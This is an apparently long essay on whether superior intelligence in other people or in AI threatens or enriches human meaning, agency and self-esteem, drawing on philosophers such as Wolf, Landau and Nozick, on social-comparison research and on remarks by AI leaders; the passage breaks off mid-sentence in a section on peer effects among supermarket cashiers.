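# Whether Superior Intelligence in Others Threatens or Enriches Human Meaning, Agency and Enjoyment

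## What the question asks

The question is whether the superior intelligence of other minds, human or artificial, threatens or enriches the meaning of a person's life, her power to act, and her enjoyment. People have always lived beside cleverer people, and philosophers have long discussed parts of the question in writing about the meaning of life, achievement and the value of work. It became more urgent in 2026, when AI systems began to settle research problems that specialists had left open for decades.

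Suppose a researcher in a hospital laboratory studies why some tumours stop responding to a drug. She is good at her work, though she could name a dozen people in her field who are better. Then she learns that a machine can pick better hypotheses than she does, make fewer mistakes and finish in days what takes her a year. She keeps her job and her pay, and her published findings are still true. What, if anything, has she lost?

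The case is already partly real. In September 2026, after the AI company OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk in Berkeley two days after the announcement. The mathematician Ken Ono told some 150 students, postdocs and professors there that the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists, which angered the audience. Aaronson could still prove theorems and enjoy it even if he is no longer needed. The students faced the possible loss of a career as well as of being needed.

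### The terms

In this report, a superior mind is a person or machine that is much more capable than a given human at most of the intellectual tasks in question. The term is relative to both the person and the set of tasks. For a researcher, a brilliant colleague may qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, because arithmetic is a small part of research. A superior mind does not have to be conscious or kind.

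Agency is making one's own choices and having those choices affect what happens. The researcher could lose either part without losing the other. If the head of her laboratory lets the machine pick the hypotheses, she no longer chooses them. She might instead keep picking her own freely, but her choices would have little effect if the machine settled every question before she reached it.

Enjoyment is pleasure and absorption in an activity or in what others have made, so it covers both the researcher's work at her bench and her reading about someone else's beautiful experiment. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) distinguishes pleasure from fulfilment. A roller coaster or a hot fudge sundae gives pleasure, while writing a book or caring for a sick friend can give fulfilment, often with a good deal of stress. Wolf thinks people can feel fulfilled only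 by something they see as worth doing. News about a machine can't make a sundae taste worse, but it can affect the researcher's fulfilment by changing what she thinks her work is worth.

Meaning in life is what makes a life worthwhile or significant, as distinct from pleasant or morally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), most analytic philosophers regard it as something good for its own sake that comes in degrees. They distinguish it from happiness using Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds its user pleasant experiences. The user could well be happy, but very few philosophers would cite that life as a meaningful one. They distinguish it from morality by pointing to people who make a scientific discovery or become excellent dancers, and whose lives seem to gain meaning although they have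 done nothing especially virtuous. Because meaning comes in degrees, the researcher's life might have become somewhat less meaningful, or less meaningful in one part, without becoming meaningless.

### What gives a life meaning

Philosophers disagree about where meaning comes from, and the researcher's case comes out differently depending on who is right.

Subjectivists hold that a person's own attitudes determine whether her life has meaning. *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life*, a survey of the debate, defines the pure form of the view as the claim that a part of a person's life gives it meaning if she cares about that part in some suitable way. If the researcher still loves her work after she hears the news, a subjectivist who ties meaning to caring, as Harry Frankfurt did, should conclude that she has lost no meaning. For a subjectivist who ties meaning to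 reaching one's most important goals, the answer depends on what her goals were. If she wanted to make the discovery herself, the machine may have made that impossible. On both views, any loss depends on what she cares about, and a change in what she cares about could undo it.

Critics find this too easy. They ask whether a man who cares only about keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, and succeeds, has found meaning. In Greek myth the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that they took pity on him and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this transformed Sisyphus's life for the better. Wolf thinks something is still missing, because nothing ever comes of the effort, and she suspects that to enjoy it so much Sisyphus must be either deluded or duller than he was. A researcher who trained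 herself to love repeating what the machine had already finished might invite the same suspicion.

Objectivists hold that some activities are worth doing whatever anyone feels about them, and nearly all of them include enquiry. But they disagree about what makes enquiry worth doing. Some think meaning comes from good consequences and count only the difference a person makes. On this view, the meaning of a researcher's work is threatened if a machine would have produced her results anyway, even if she never finds out and stays cheerful. Other objectivists locate meaning in creativity, or in exercising one's reason in exceptional ways. For them she may have lost nothing, because she reasons as well as she did before, although a machine that reasons better could make her best thinking look ordinary. Most objectivists agree that meaning requires doing something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of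 Philosophy notes, which ties meaning closely to agency. A few recent writers argue instead that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning.

Wolf combines the subjective and objective conditions: "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and the person must also be able to do something about the thing she loves. Loving worthless things isn't enough, and neither is producing value one doesn't care about. If Sisyphus's stone happened to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, but he took no interest in this, Wolf doubts that his life would be any more meaningful. The researcher still loves her subject and the subject still deserves it, so for Wolf, whether her work stays meaningful depends on what she can still do. Wolf counts protecting, promoting or honouring a valuable thing as well as creating it. If honouring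 is enough, a researcher who studies, teaches and looks after what the machine finds keeps a good part of the meaning she had.

An earlier essay of Wolf's is less reassuring. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* draws from it a definition of meaning that requires a person to be "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in a project of positive value. Under the heading "Bankrupt", the handout describes a scientist who fails the success requirement because someone else announces a breakthrough weeks before her own research would have yielded the same result, making her life's work useless. She loved a worthwhile subject and worked hard at it, but on this version of the theory, being a few weeks late was enough to make her work meaningless.

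### Goods that depend on how others do

In *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, Joshua Lewis Thomas asks why a person should care who achieves a goal first. He imagines two scientists, Andy and Beth, who both hope to cure cancer. There is money for only one of them, and either would succeed with it. Beth wants only for suffering to end, so she doesn't care who gets the grant. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he wants the grant himself, even if Beth is a much better scientist and her cure would be cheaper and more effective. Thomas infers that the desire for meaning is partly a desire to get something for oneself, and he compares Andy with an athlete who would often rather leave a record unbroken than see a rival break it. The argument depends on each scientist having a single motive. A real researcher presumably has both, and the news about the machine will affect each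 differently.

Andy wants a comparative good, one whose value to a person depends on how others do. Rank and being first are both comparative goods. The cure is not one, because a patient recovers just as well whoever found it. Understanding isn't one either, since one person's grasp of why a tumour resists a drug doesn't reduce anyone else's.

In practice the two kinds of good often occur together. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) recalls that he announced his best theorem in an informal remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it and perhaps even have the theorem named after them. He now thinks this was foolish, because once he had claimed the result, anyone who wrote it up could gain understanding but not the credit, and so had no incentive to do it. In *Mathematics of the Future*,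 Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want their profession to turn away from this "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and towards deep understanding, judgment and communication. Under their proposal, mathematicians would place their hopes in goods that a faster prover can't take from them simply by being faster.

People can want things that depend on how others do without being vain. A village doctor who never cared about her rank may find that her patients need her less when a better doctor moves in. She has lost something that depended on how good other doctors were, but she wanted it for her patients' sake.

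### Being better, taking over, wishing well

If a machine can do a researcher's work better than she can, it doesn't follow that the machine will take over that work, or that it will act for or against her interests, though she will be tempted to draw these conclusions.

The dozen people in her field who are better than she is have been for years, but they work on other problems, and she has had plenty to do. Someone can also take over a task without being better at it. The scientist in Wolf's example lost to a rival who was a few weeks ahead and perhaps no cleverer. Andy loses if Beth gets the grant, even when the two are equals, because there is only one grant. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, told Big Think that he has a similar worry about present AI, which looks so much more intelligent than it is that people hand it tasks and judgments they should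 have kept.

Nyholm thinks AI's effect on meaning depends on which tasks it takes over. It adds to meaning if it takes over meaningless chores and leaves people the meaningful activities, and it threatens meaning if it does the reverse. He borrows a distinction from the political theorist Rob Goodman between outcome goods, such as a finished painting or a research finding, and process goods, which lie in the activity of painting or researching. A machine can give a researcher a finding, but she will have the experience of working it out only if she still does some of that work herself.

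No one can tell from a mind's capability alone whether it will wish a person well or be indifferent to her. A superior mind that wished her well might do all her work to spare her the trouble, and so leave her redundant, because the result would come about without her effort. An indifferent one might ignore her field.

Surveys of feeling seldom separate these facts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* describes an MIT poll of 268 early-career mathematicians, published on 29 October 2026. About 70% rated their chances of staying in mathematics lower than in mid-July, and 9% rated them higher. But the question was about careers, so the figures don't show whether a pessimistic respondent expects fewer jobs, sees no point in proving what a machine can prove, or dislikes the work that will be left.

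How close is the researcher's machine to existing? Computers have done sums better than people for decades, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, in four games out of five. Etingof and Gerovitch write that by October 2026 language models could produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help. AI seems less able to choose what to work on. Christina Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes AI systems that propose a strategy, split a problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one, while a human mathematician frames the question and steers. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience judges that today's AI, working alone, most likely could not have come up with the mathematics of compressed sensing, which made MRI scans much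 faster, because that depended on asking the right questions. This is one expert's guess, and nobody has tested it. AI also makes plain mistakes, and OpenAI has retracted some of the mathematics papers its model wrote. This evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so it is weak evidence about the hospital laboratory, where the only check may be a slow experiment.

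There are three competing positions on how a superior mind affects people like the researcher. The first is that superiority is harmless in itself. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, leans toward this view when he observes that most people are not the best at anything. If that is right, whatever hurts the researcher must come from the takeover of her tasks, from a mind that doesn't wish her well, or from her own attachment to rank. The second position is that superiority enriches her life, because abler minds can teach her, make things she enjoys and answer questions she wanted answered. The third is that it threatens her, either by taking away goods she can have only while nobody does much better, or by leaving her redundant or without influence even when the superior mind is kind. A person can consistently give different answers for different goods. For example, the researcher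 might enjoy her subject more than ever because she can read results she could never have reached, but have less say in where it goes.

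## How another's superiority affects self-esteem and human standing

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes a well-known argument that superiority is harmless in itself. He thinks it is very likely a mistake to believe that a task becomes meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them much. When he spends a day trying to get better at a video game or faster at cycling up a mountain, it hardly matters to him that someone else is far better. People who want a sense of accomplishment, or even competition, could still spend years on a very hard project, as people now do when they found companies or try to become Hollywood actors. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, which don't require being smarter than everyone else.

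He repeated the argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time in a list of risks. He calls purpose a matter of attitude and says people can find it in stories and projects they love, so long as society breaks the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile. He admits that society may handle that change badly.

The argument claims that a task can stay worth doing when someone else does it better, and that people who know they are not the best mostly don't mind. The first claim, about value, needs different support from the second, about psychology, because a researcher could be right to think her work worthwhile and still feel crushed by a machine that does it better.

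### Whether a meaningful life has to be outstanding

Iddo Landau, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, defends the claim about value in *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World* (2017). He argues against perfectionism about meaning, the assumption that a meaningful life must contain some perfection or some rare and difficult achievement. According to a 2017 review in NDPR, a journal of philosophy reviews, Landau counts a life as meaningful if it has enough aspects that are valuable enough. That definition doesn't depend on anyone else's life, so a machine's brilliance doesn't affect whether a researcher who does competent work, brings up a child and looks after her friends has a meaningful life.

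Landau finds perfectionist assumptions in the work of well-known philosophers. Richard Taylor, who imagined the contented Sisyphus, later asked for a life that creates something no one else ever has. Robert Nozick wrote that a significant life makes a permanent difference to the world and leaves traces. A more intelligent machine would make these demanding standards even harder to meet. A researcher could create nothing new in her field if the machine made every discovery first, and her traces might not last long if it soon surpassed whatever she found.

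Landau (2024), in *Competitive Value, Noncompetitive Value, and Life's Meaning*, argues that noncompetitive value is on the whole the better source of meaning. Competitive value is less relevant to meaning in life, harder to get, and more dependent on luck and other people's actions. It also more often brings stress, hypocrisy and aggression. Landau distinguishes pursuing competitive value from taking part in a competition. A woman who runs a marathon only to finish it is in a race, but a faster runner can't take away what she is after. If she runs only to win, her satisfaction depends on who else enters, and a machine that enters every race would be close to the worst rival she could have.

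Landau does not think people must be the best, or even do their best. His article *On the Common Claim That One Must Fulfil One's Potential* concludes that doing one's best and fulfilling one's potential can contribute to a meaningful life, but that they are not necessary for one and sometimes make a life less meaningful. For example, a researcher might spend every evening in the laboratory and hardly know her daughter.

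Some philosophers will resist this because they reserve the word "meaningful" for outstanding lives. Matheson (2024), in *Perfectionism and Vulgarianism About a Meaningful Life*, thinks Landau is unlikely to persuade them, but adds that they must take constant care to appreciate the value of lives they regard as good but not meaningful. On their view, most people have no meaning to lose, but an exceptional scientist could lose hers if a machine made her work ordinary. Even she may be safe if "outstanding" means outstanding among humans, a distinction that hardly mattered when there were only humans to compare. *The Ordinary Meaningful Life* (Glasgow 2022) goes further by developing an alternative to the common view that being important makes a life exceptionally meaningful.

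The NDPR reviewers raise a more serious difficulty. If your sister wins a Nobel Peace Prize, something of great value has come into your life, but it doesn't seem to make your life more meaningful unless you helped her. By the same reasoning, a machine's cure for a cancer adds meaning to the researcher's life only if she helped bring it about, even if it came from her field and her hospital. Landau's argument can therefore reassure her if the machine is only better than she is, but not if it leaves her nothing valuable to do.

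### Why people judge themselves against others

Even if Landau is right about what people should think, they may not see themselves that way. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball jump shots in 150 tries, while everyone else there can sink only one. He and his neighbours think he is very good until the professional player Jerry West comes along. Nozick's other example, which could have been written in 2026, is a mathematician who works hard and occasionally proves a nice theorem, then discovers a group of people who settle his conjectures almost as soon as he thinks of them and prove much deeper results of their own.

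Neither man has got worse, and the villager still sinks one shot in ten. But both conclude that they were never very good, because in Nozick's view people can tell that they do something well only by comparing it with what others do or could do.

Nozick builds a simple model from this, which he offers as a framework for discussion and not as a contribution to psychology. People vary along many dimensions that they value, such as wealth, intelligence or athletic skill. A person has a factual score on each dimension, and she evaluates that score as excellent, poor or something in between, partly by comparing it with the scores of a "reference group" of similar beings. She also gives each dimension a weight. Some people then form an overall estimate of themselves by adding up:

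self-estimate = (weight 1 × evaluation 1) + (weight 2 × evaluation 2) + ...

Suppose the researcher gives research a weight of 0.6 and friendship a weight of 0.4, and rates herself 8 out of 10 for research and 7 for friendship. Her estimate of herself is 4.8 + 2.8 = 7.6. If she then judges her research against the machine's and lowers its rating to 2, her estimate falls to 1.2 + 2.8 = 4.0, although her research is as good as ever. She can recover some of the loss by deciding that friendship matters more. If she swaps the two weights, her estimate rises to 0.8 + 4.2 = 5.0.

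Not everyone judges themselves by adding up their standing on different dimensions in this way. Nozick thinks some people feel all right about themselves if they do well on one reasonably important dimension, and for someone like that, the researcher's friendships would be enough. Others think badly of themselves if they fail on any important dimension, and the machine's arrival could severely damage their self-esteem.

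If the model is correct, Amodei could be right about people today and wrong about people among superior machines. Most people seldom meet the best person at what they do. Nozick remarks that a person can ignore someone who has done more elsewhere much more easily than someone she faces every day. He gives the example of a factory recently started by a former worker, where the workers must keep asking themselves "why not me?" People can also give more weight to what they do well, so a poor mathematician can be proud of her cooking. If every desk had a machine that was better at everything, people could not avoid it or turn to a skill that it lacked.

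A superior machine would lower people's self-esteem only if they included it in their reference group, the similar beings with whom they compare themselves. Nozick observes that nobody gains self-esteem by reflecting that she, unlike animals, has an opposable thumb and can speak. The reverse is probably true as well, since few runners think less of themselves because a cheetah is faster. If people regard the machine as they regard the cheetah, they will go on comparing themselves with one another, and a machine that beats everyone at everything leaves the differences between them unchanged. A man who is the best basketball player in his village because he can sink 15 shots will still be the best player there after a machine learns to sink 150.

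Those differences are also a reason to doubt that society can simply detach self-worth from economic value, as Amodei hopes. If people stopped ranking one another by wealth, Nozick expects that they might agree on another dimension, perhaps looks, athletic prowess or sympathy for others, and that those who did badly on it would feel inferior instead. A central campaign against the old ranking could create a new one, because people would judge one another by their contributions to the campaign. Telling a person at the bottom of every ranking that she has made more of her abilities than most people does not help either, since this only ranks her on one more dimension. Nozick puts more hope in a society whose members disagree about what matters, because each person then has a better chance of finding something that she does reasonably well and that at least some others value.

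Nozick allows an exception for qualities such as wisdom and holiness. It makes sense to want to be as wise or holy as possible, but it would be bizarre to want to be the wisest or holiest person alive. He suspects that the most important things may all be non-comparative in this way, a view quite close to Landau's. He thinks the exception is of great personal interest but explains little about how most people behave.

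### Classmates, friends and machines

Research in schools bears out much of Nozick's picture. *Dimensional comparison theory* (Marsh, 2014) explains that students judge their abilities partly against their classmates, partly against their own past work, and also by comparing their own results across subjects. The comparison with classmates produces the big-fish-little-pond effect, in which a student thinks less of her ability in a school full of able students than she would in an ordinary one.

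Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau (2003), in *Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept*, looked for this effect in 103,558 fifteen-year-olds from 26 countries, who took the same achievement tests and answered the same questions about their academic ability. They in effect compared students who had equal results but attended schools with different averages. In all 26 countries, the students in higher-scoring schools rated themselves lower. The average effect was −0.20, so when the school average was one standard deviation higher, students' opinion of their ability was roughly a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

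The effect is modest. Students weren't assigned to schools at random, so some of it may reflect existing differences between the students at each school, and a student who thinks less of her algebra may still be happy with her life. Still, the effect suggests that other people's superiority does matter to us. Students in ordinary schools presumably knew that there were abler students elsewhere in the country, but abler students made a difference when they were in the same building.

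Being near an abler person can also be a pleasure. The psychologist Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model tries to explain when it is pleasant and when it hurts. *Some affective consequences of social comparison and reflection processes* (Tesser and Millar, 1988) describes two opposing processes. In the first, comparison, another person's better performance threatens a person's view of herself if the task is highly relevant to that view. In the second, reflection, which takes over when the task has little relevance for her, she shares in the other's success, as people do when they boast about a brother who plays the violin. Both effects are stronger the closer the two people are.

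A simplified formula, made up for illustration and much cruder than the model, shows how the three factors combine:

effect = closeness × performance × (1 − 2 × relevance)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and performance is how much better the other person does. Suppose the researcher has a friend with closeness 0.8 and performance 0.9. If the friend excels at singing, which has a relevance of only 0.2 to the researcher, the effect is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = +0.43, and the friend's success raises her self-esteem. If the friend excels at cancer research, which has a relevance of 0.9, the effect is 0.8 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.58, and the success lowers her self-esteem. The effect changes sign at a relevance of 0.5.

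If a machine with a performance of 1 and a closeness of only 0.1 replaces the friend, the effect in cancer research is 0.1 × 1 × (−0.8) = −0.08. The machine is better than the friend but does about a seventh of the harm. It also gives her little to be proud of, since even in singing it would raise her self-esteem by only 0.06. These results depend on the guess that people feel little closeness to machines. Someone who talks to an AI assistant all day may grow closer to it, and at a closeness of 0.6 the effect would be −0.48, almost as bad as the friend's.

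In Tesser's model, a person threatened by another's better performance can pull away from the other person, care less about the task, or try to make the other do worse. In *Some Effects of Task Relevance and Friendship on Helping* (1980), Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested whether people would sabotage their friends. Participants gave clues to help a friend and a stranger guess words. When the experimenters presented the game as a test of important abilities, participants tended to give harder clues to the friend than to the stranger. When the experimenters played down its importance, participants gave the friend the easier clues.

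A researcher can't do much to hinder a machine by giving it bad clues, and it would be odd to try. She can instead protect her self-esteem by caring less about the task. But if she stops caring about tumours, then on Wolf's account she also loses the love of her subject that helped to make her work meaningful, and with it some of the meaning in her life. She has a similar choice with able colleagues, who are close to her and work on the same problems, although they can give her a good deal in return.

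### Losing a job to a person or to a robot

If people compare themselves less with machines than with one another, losing to a machine should hurt their self-esteem less. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) tested this with job loss. They found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather lose their own jobs to robots.

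The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) describes 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In one scenario, 67% of participants judging as outside observers preferred that a human rather than a robot replace a worker, but only 40% did when their own jobs were at risk (Workplace Insight, 2019). Participants reported more anger, frustration and sadness when they imagined robots rather than humans taking over other people's jobs, but a human successor upset them more when the job was their own.

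The researchers attribute the reversal to comparison. Someone who loses her job to a robot measures herself against it less than she would against a person, so it threatens her sense of her own worth less. The Technical University of Munich reports that the threat was also smaller when participants imagined a human successor who relied on technology such as AI. The threat seems to come from the other person's own ability, so a successor who owes her success to software reflects less badly on the person she replaced.

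The same people saw robots as the greater danger to their economic future, so losing a job to a machine can do more harm to a person's prospects even if it hurts her pride less. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, suggests that people who lose a job to a robot need new skills more than a boost to their self-esteem. Boston University's summary, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot over being replaced by a human?*, adds that retraining could also ease people's fear that their skills are going out of date.

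These results partly support Amodei's claim about psychology. The participants were choosing the less bad of two bad outcomes, and preferring the robot doesn't mean that losing to it wouldn't hurt their self-worth. Two-fifths would still have chosen the human. Many participants were only imagining the loss, although the researchers saw the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed.

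The study's date also matters, because in 2019 people could easily think of a robot or a piece of software as a different kind of thing from themselves. A system that discusses a researcher's hypotheses with her in fluent English, and then improves on them, may be harder to leave out of the group she compares herself with. Lee Sedol, at least, seems to have counted AlphaGo as a rival, since he retired from professional Go in 2019 partly because there was now an opponent he could not beat.

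### The standing of the species

The participants in these studies disliked robots most when they thought about other people's jobs. Some of that dislike may have come from worry about the economy, and some from a feeling on behalf of human beings in general, which a person could have even if machines never affected her own work.

In *Die vierte Kränkung*, or "the fourth affront", the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds AI to a list of affronts to humanity that Sigmund Freud drew up in 1917. A Bloomberg opinion column published in Mint in 2026 summarises the list. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin gave humans the same ancestors as apes. Freud counted his own work as the third blow because he had argued that the unconscious guides people's minds more than their reason or will does. Safranski thinks people can no longer regard intelligence as what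 makes them special, since machines made of dead matter will surpass them at many or even all intellectual tasks. The blow is especially humiliating because people built the machines.

Safranski is nonetheless an optimist. He argues that after the earlier affronts, people were wrong to settle on intelligence as their special quality and should have chosen *Geist*, or spirit, which includes an inner life of suffering, hope and fear. He sees a danger that people will mistake a masterful imitation of humanity for the real thing, like the young man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, who falls in love with a woman and goes mad when she turns out to be a robot.

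The columnist in Mint objects that Safranski presumes AI can never become conscious, when people are only beginning to understand what consciousness is. Nozick's account of self-esteem suggests another problem. Everyone has an inner life, so having one can't raise anyone's self-esteem, any more than having a thumb can. Even if Safranski is right that an inner life distinguishes humans from AI, that might offer little to a researcher who wanted to be good at research. By the same reasoning, if she never drew self-esteem from belonging to the cleverest species, she won't lose any when humans are no longer the cleverest.

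Ordinary readers seem to make Safranski's move on their own. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) had some participants read about advances in AI and others read about something else, then asked them all how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people tend to think machines lack, such as having a personality, being moral and having relationships.

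People who change their view of what sets humans apart after a machine matches a human ability may be acting from wounded pride, but they could also be reasoning sensibly. Someone who learns that a machine can calculate has learned that calculating doesn't set humans apart, and she may look for another distinguishing trait without feeling hurt. But if she redefines humanity each time a machine learns something new, her definition will end up as only a list of things machines can't do yet.

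Guy Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014) is about the size of the universe, not AI, but its account of significance can help in judging whether superior intelligence would lower humanity's standing. Kahane argues that a thing's significance depends on how its value compares with the other value around it. The vastness of the universe therefore doesn't make human life insignificant, as people often feel it does, because empty space has no value. Humans might have immense cosmic significance if there is no other intelligent life, and very little if the universe is full of it. At present nobody can tell which is true.

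Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human lives contain 100 units of value and the rest of the universe contains none. If people then build minds whose existence contains 900 units, the human share of all value falls from 100% to 10%, although human lives contain as much value as before. If the machines have no inner life and nothing about them is valuable for its own sake, they add nothing to the total, and the human share stays at 100% however clever they are. Unless a great discovery has value whoever or whatever makes it, humanity's significance in Kahane's sense depends on whether machines come to matter in themselves, and their intelligence alone can't reduce it. Whether a machine could be conscious, a question Safranski passes over, is therefore more important than whether it is cleverer than us.

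Even a drop to a tenth needn't make anyone's life less meaningful. Landau devotes a chapter of his book to the complaint that human actions are negligible from the perspective of the whole universe. According to NDPR, he often answers such complaints by first doubting that they are true and then arguing that life can be meaningful even if they are. The second reply seems right here, because a child's recovery from leukaemia matters just as much to her parents however many other beings the universe contains.

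### What "superhuman" measures

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, University of Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to ranking AI as "superhuman", arguing that the word means "human, but more so". People call Superman superhuman because, besides being strong, he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts more intensely than they do. A forklift can also lift heavy things and a cheetah can outrun a sprinter, but people don't call either superhuman.

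The people who build AI use the word "superhuman" differently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter similarly defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Vallor points out that the British computer Colossus was breaking codes faster than people could in the Second World War. She thinks that if beating people at one task doesn't make a machine superhuman, beating them at many tasks does so only if we assume that a human being is a versatile machine for completing tasks. Much of what people do isn't about completing tasks, and a father who looks for the most efficient way to play with his daughter, for example, has misunderstood what he is doing.

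Vallor put her objection to Bengio at a conference in September 2023. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. She doubts that the brain is a computer but accepts that it might be one at the most basic level. Her objection, either way, is that human intelligence includes much more than the tasks at which AI systems compete.

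Part of Vallor's case is factual. She says that today's AI isn't conscious and feels nothing, and she is as confident about this as Safranski is, so the columnist's doubt applies to her as well. The other part is a claim about value, that a person is worth more than the work she completed today. This would be true even if machines became conscious, and it doesn't depend on machines being unable to do certain tasks, so their recent progress in mathematics doesn't weaken it. Vallor also has a good reason to care about a word. Employers have tried since the start of the industrial age to get people to see themselves as inefficient machines, and she fears that talk of superhuman AI will finally convince them.

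Vallor's argument is less helpful to someone who cared about the task itself. A researcher can agree that she is much more than her output and still mind that a machine does her research better. In Nozick's terms, Vallor is asking her to give less weight to task output, but she gave it a high weight because she loves the work.

Vallor does offer the researcher some encouragement. She agrees with the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 that people often begin to treasure an activity when technology has almost displaced it. Skilled cooking has more prestige now than it had in the late twentieth century, after the microwave arrived, and the treadmill didn't stop people from running outdoors. But a microwave dinner is usually worse than a good cook's, so the cook can still be proud of the result as well as the cooking. If the machine's hypotheses are better than the researcher's, she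 can take pride only in how she reached hers. Plenty of runners are satisfied with that kind of pride, knowing that a car would get them home sooner. But hospitals pay for findings, and an employer who fully agrees with Vallor about human worth can still buy the machine.

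## Working with people more able than oneself

If the hospital buys the machine, the researcher may well work with it before she loses anything to it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks people like her should look forward to working with such machines. In March 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an Nvidia conference that humans would be the bosses of future AI systems, even superintelligent ones. Shibu (2025), in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, quotes his prediction of "a staff of superintelligent, beautiful people kind of working for us". LeCun said he likes working with people smarter than he is, and called it "the greatest thing in the world".

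He had argued this more fully a year earlier in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that a manager needn't feel threatened by staff who are smarter than she is, and that people needn't feel threatened by a staff of smarter machines for the same reason. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun expects AI systems to work like diligent research assistants for a long time, with scientists telling them what to work on. In May 2026 he said more simply that "everyone is going to be a boss" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*).

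Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, draws the same lesson from his own career. In a 2026 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he says the sixty people around him all went to better schools than he did and know their fields more deeply. They are "all superhuman to me", he says, yet he sits in the middle and coordinates them. Huang once washed dishes for a living, and he asks what lets a dishwasher do that. He answers that determination and a tolerance for pain are different from intelligence. In an earlier interview, transcribed in Sozai's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s Vision for the Future*, he says that thousands of people at his company do their jobs far better than he could, and that this has never made him feel unnecessary but gives him the confidence to try more ambitious things.

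These reports from experience deserve some weight, but LeCun moves between three relationships. He says he enjoys working *with* smarter people, as colleagues do. His example is a group of employees, who take instructions, and he concludes that everyone will be a boss, who gives them. A person could love being a colleague and hate being a boss, as many good scientists do when they have to run a department.

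Huang's example has a similar weakness. He feels necessary partly because he runs the company, and his sixty experts need his decisions whether or not they are cleverer than he is. A junior engineer at Nvidia also works with brilliant people, but she can't infer from Huang's position that her own is safe. LeCun could reply that AI will put everyone in Huang's position. That may be true of the researcher's relationship with her machines, but her boss will get a staff of machines too, and he may then question whether he still needs her.

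LeCun's own advice on management raises another difficulty. He told Manyika that a laboratory that wants breakthroughs should hire the best people, point them in a good direction and "get out of the way", since a manager who interferes too much will get only the results he expected. If he is right, a good boss should decide less the further her staff surpasses her. Manyika asked whether people should therefore hire the best AI systems and get out of their way. LeCun said this would make sense only if the field had already found all the main ideas it needs, which he doesn't believe. His answer is about current AI, so it leaves open how much a boss would have left to decide once those ideas are found, even if her staff always obeyed.

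### What people gain from abler colleagues

Research on people can test part of LeCun's claim. Economists have often measured how people's work changes when someone more able joins or leaves them, but they have seldom asked whether people enjoyed working with that person.

In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) studied cashiers in a large American supermarket chain. The tills recorded every item each cashier scanned over two years, so the researchers could compare a cashier's speed from one ten-minute period to the next as colleagues started and finished their shifts. When the average ability of a cashier's co-workers rose by 10%, she worked about 1.5% faster. For someone who scans 20 items a minute, that is roughly 18 more items an hour. The estimate in their 2006 draft was 1.7%.

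The result could easily have gone the other way. In Mas and Moretti's model, a manager can see how long the queues are, and so how fast the cashiers are working on average, but she gets only a rough impression of each one. She pays each cashier according to her best guess:

pay = average output + b × (impression of this cashier − average impression)

Here b is close to 0 if the manager's impressions are worthless and close to 1 if they are accurate. If one of N cashiers does an extra unit of work, her pay goes up by b × (1 − 1/N) + 1/N. With ten cashiers and b = 0.2, that comes to 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28, so she gets about a quarter of the value of her extra work. When a fast colleague arrives, average output rises and everyone's pay rises with it. A little more money matters less to people who already have more, so if cashiers cared only about pay and effort, the others would work less hard after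 an abler colleague joined them.

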